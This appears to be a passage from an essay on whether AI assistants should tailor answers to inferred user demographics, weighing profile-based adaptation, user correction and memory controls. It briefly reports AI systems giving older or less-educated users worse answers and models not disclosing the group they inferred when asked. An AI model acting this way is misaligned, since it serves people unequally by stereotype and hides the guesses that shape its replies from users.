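Developers can let an assistant adapt to whatever cues it picks up. Eloundou and colleagues present the argument that in some contexts this could maximise the benefit a user can expect. The user doesn't have to do anything, and the assistant can help people who don't know what to request. The warehouse worker can't ask for an explanation of tipping without first knowing that tipping is an issue. But the same paper also objects that a name is not a reliable guide to a person's demographics. Even an accurate profile can mislead an assistant. The agent in PersonaCUABench saw its users' profiles and gave older people shorter, less complete answers.

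The stricter policy is to adapt only to what the user has said. It respects people who don't want to be typecast, but it leaves users to explain any relevant background themselves, which is probably hardest for those who write the least fluent requests. It is also difficult to enforce. Yan and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping. Neplenbroek and colleagues could shift a model's internal state towards the identity a user had stated, but when they shifted it towards having no information about the user's identity, its answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

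Users who state their background may also still be treated badly. The users who got worse science answers from Claude had stated their education. A specific request can be more useful than a description of the user. "No deposit, please" tells an assistant what it needs to know for a booking, while "I'm a recent immigrant" may lead it to guess what the user needs.

A developer can also show users the inferred profile and let them correct it, as Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues tried this with 18 regular ChatGPT users in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026). A tool read each person's chat history and listed what a language model could infer from it. The participants rated 215 of these inferences. They picked about half themselves, and the tool picked the rest because they were sensitive.

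The participants were more curious than upset, and judged 77% of the inferences accurate, but 14 of the 18 found at least one that made them uncomfortable. Among the uncomfortable inferences, 22 were wrong and 15 were right. One participant saw a habit inferred from a single request and wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." Another felt exposed by an inference about legal records and gender identity. A correction button would satisfy the first participant, but the second would need a way to stop the inference from being used or shared.

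People's comfort with an inferred profile depends on who uses it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average comfort was 3.75 with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it, and 2.34 with outside services acting on it. The participants were fluent English speakers who knew AI well. People with an uncertain immigration status might be less comfortable with any company holding a guess about it.

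Users have only partial control over what chatbots remember about them. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) reports that users can view and delete the memories they asked to save, but for memories inferred from past chats it mentions only a switch to turn them on or off. Even if users could see the profile a model writes about them, it might leave out guesses that shape the model's answers, since Gemma and Llama hardly ever named the group they had inferred when a user asked.

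For a single dinner, an assistant can state its assumption without building a profile of the user. It could suggest two cheap restaurants and say that it looked only at places that don't require a deposit, in case the group would prefer somewhere fancier. The worker can correct that in a few words, and the assistant never has to mention or store a guess about where they come from or what they earn.
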